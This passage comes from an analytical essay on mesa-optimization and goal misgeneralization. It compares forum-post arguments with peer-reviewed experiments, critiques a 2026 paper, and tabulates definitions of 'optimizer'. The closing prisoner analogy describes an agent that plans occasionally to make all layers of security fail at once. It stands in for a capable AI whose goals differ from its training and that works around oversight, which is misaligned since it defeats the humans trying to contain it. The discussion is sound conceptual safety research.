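Langosco and colleagues took both of their maze environments from forum posts, the keys and chests from one by Barnett and the maze with cheese from one by Hubinger. Barnett's argument that people don't fit the definition, Hubinger's revised terms and Demski's prospectus also appeared as forum posts, as did the main arguments about general-purpose search and the reduction for minimal circuits. Work on goal misgeneralization therefore brought the part that experimenters could measure into the peer-reviewed literature, but not the claim that training favours internal search.

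A later paper can easily blur this difference by citing both together. *Institutional AI*, the January 2026 paper that calls mesa-optimization likely in capable systems, repeats the compression argument without the 2019 warnings that the argument was speculative. It hedges about whether a mesa-optimizer's goals will differ from the intended ones, but not in the same way about whether training will produce mesa-optimizers, which is the less certain step.

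*Institutional AI* then describes studies of goal misgeneralization as the most direct evidence that goals emerge spontaneously. It lists mesa-optimization and goal misgeneralization as separate mechanisms, so it doesn't present CoinRun as proof of internal search. But a reader who sees the two together could easily think the experiments confirm the compression argument. The paper's practical proposal, to monitor groups of AI agents and penalize harmful conduct, depends much less on internal search than this part of its case does.

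### Substituting each definition into the claim

To see how much the claim "training favours learned optimizers" depends on its definition, one can replace "learned optimizers" with each proposed meaning.

| Meaning of "optimizer" | The claim after substitution | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Searches internally with an explicit objective | Training favours networks that compare candidates by a stored standard | Unsupported as a general claim, though a few networks come close |
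| Reaches its target from a broad basin of attraction | Training favours networks that succeed from many starting points | Nearly trivial for conditions like those in training; testable for others |
| Is best predicted by a goal | Training favours networks whose behaviour fits a goal | Trivial if an observer can choose any goal afterwards; testable if the observer lists the goals first |
| Adapts when the consequences of its actions change | Training favours networks that respond to such changes | Nearly trivial if the system includes training; testable for the finished network |
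| Does general-purpose search | Training favours one procedure that accepts many goals | Testable if only inputs and outputs matter; unsupported as a claim about a single internal procedure |

The trivial versions are true mainly because training selects for success, which was Ngo's objection to Demski's broad category of mesa-controllers. The testable versions depend on what happens when conditions change, so they could be false. Trained networks might usually fail in new mazes, in which case training would not favour learned optimizers in that sense.

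People can go wrong by using evidence for one version of the claim to support another. The CoinRun result supports the claim that a trained agent's behaviour can fit a goal in new conditions. It isn't evidence that the agent searches by comparing candidates, and finding no search in the agent wouldn't undermine the result.

### What a vague concept can still do

The co-author who agreed with Shah was willing to give up the claim that agents are well described as optimizers. But he still held that a system's own goals generally differ from the criterion that training used to select it, a claim that makes sense on almost any account of goals, including one based only on prediction. He thought that talking only about bad generalization would discard a useful idea about why a capable system might do something terrible.

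Another commenter on Barnett's essay defended the idea of explicit optimization with a story about three prisoners. Alice thinks only about escape. Carol would walk out if she found an open door, but she makes no plans. Bob behaves much like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the other hour working on his escape. If the prison has five independent layers of security, each 90% reliable, there is a 99.999% chance that Carol will stay inside. Bob will look for a way to make all five layers fail at once, so he is nearly as dangerous as Alice, even though he isn't trying to escape for most of the day.

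A little planning toward the wrong goal could cause a disaster, so the story is a good answer to the objection that people, or networks, rarely search explicitly. Guards can reasonably take precautions against Bob without precisely defining an escape planner. But to say how many of their prisoners are like him, they have to decide how much planning counts, and the number will depend on that choice.
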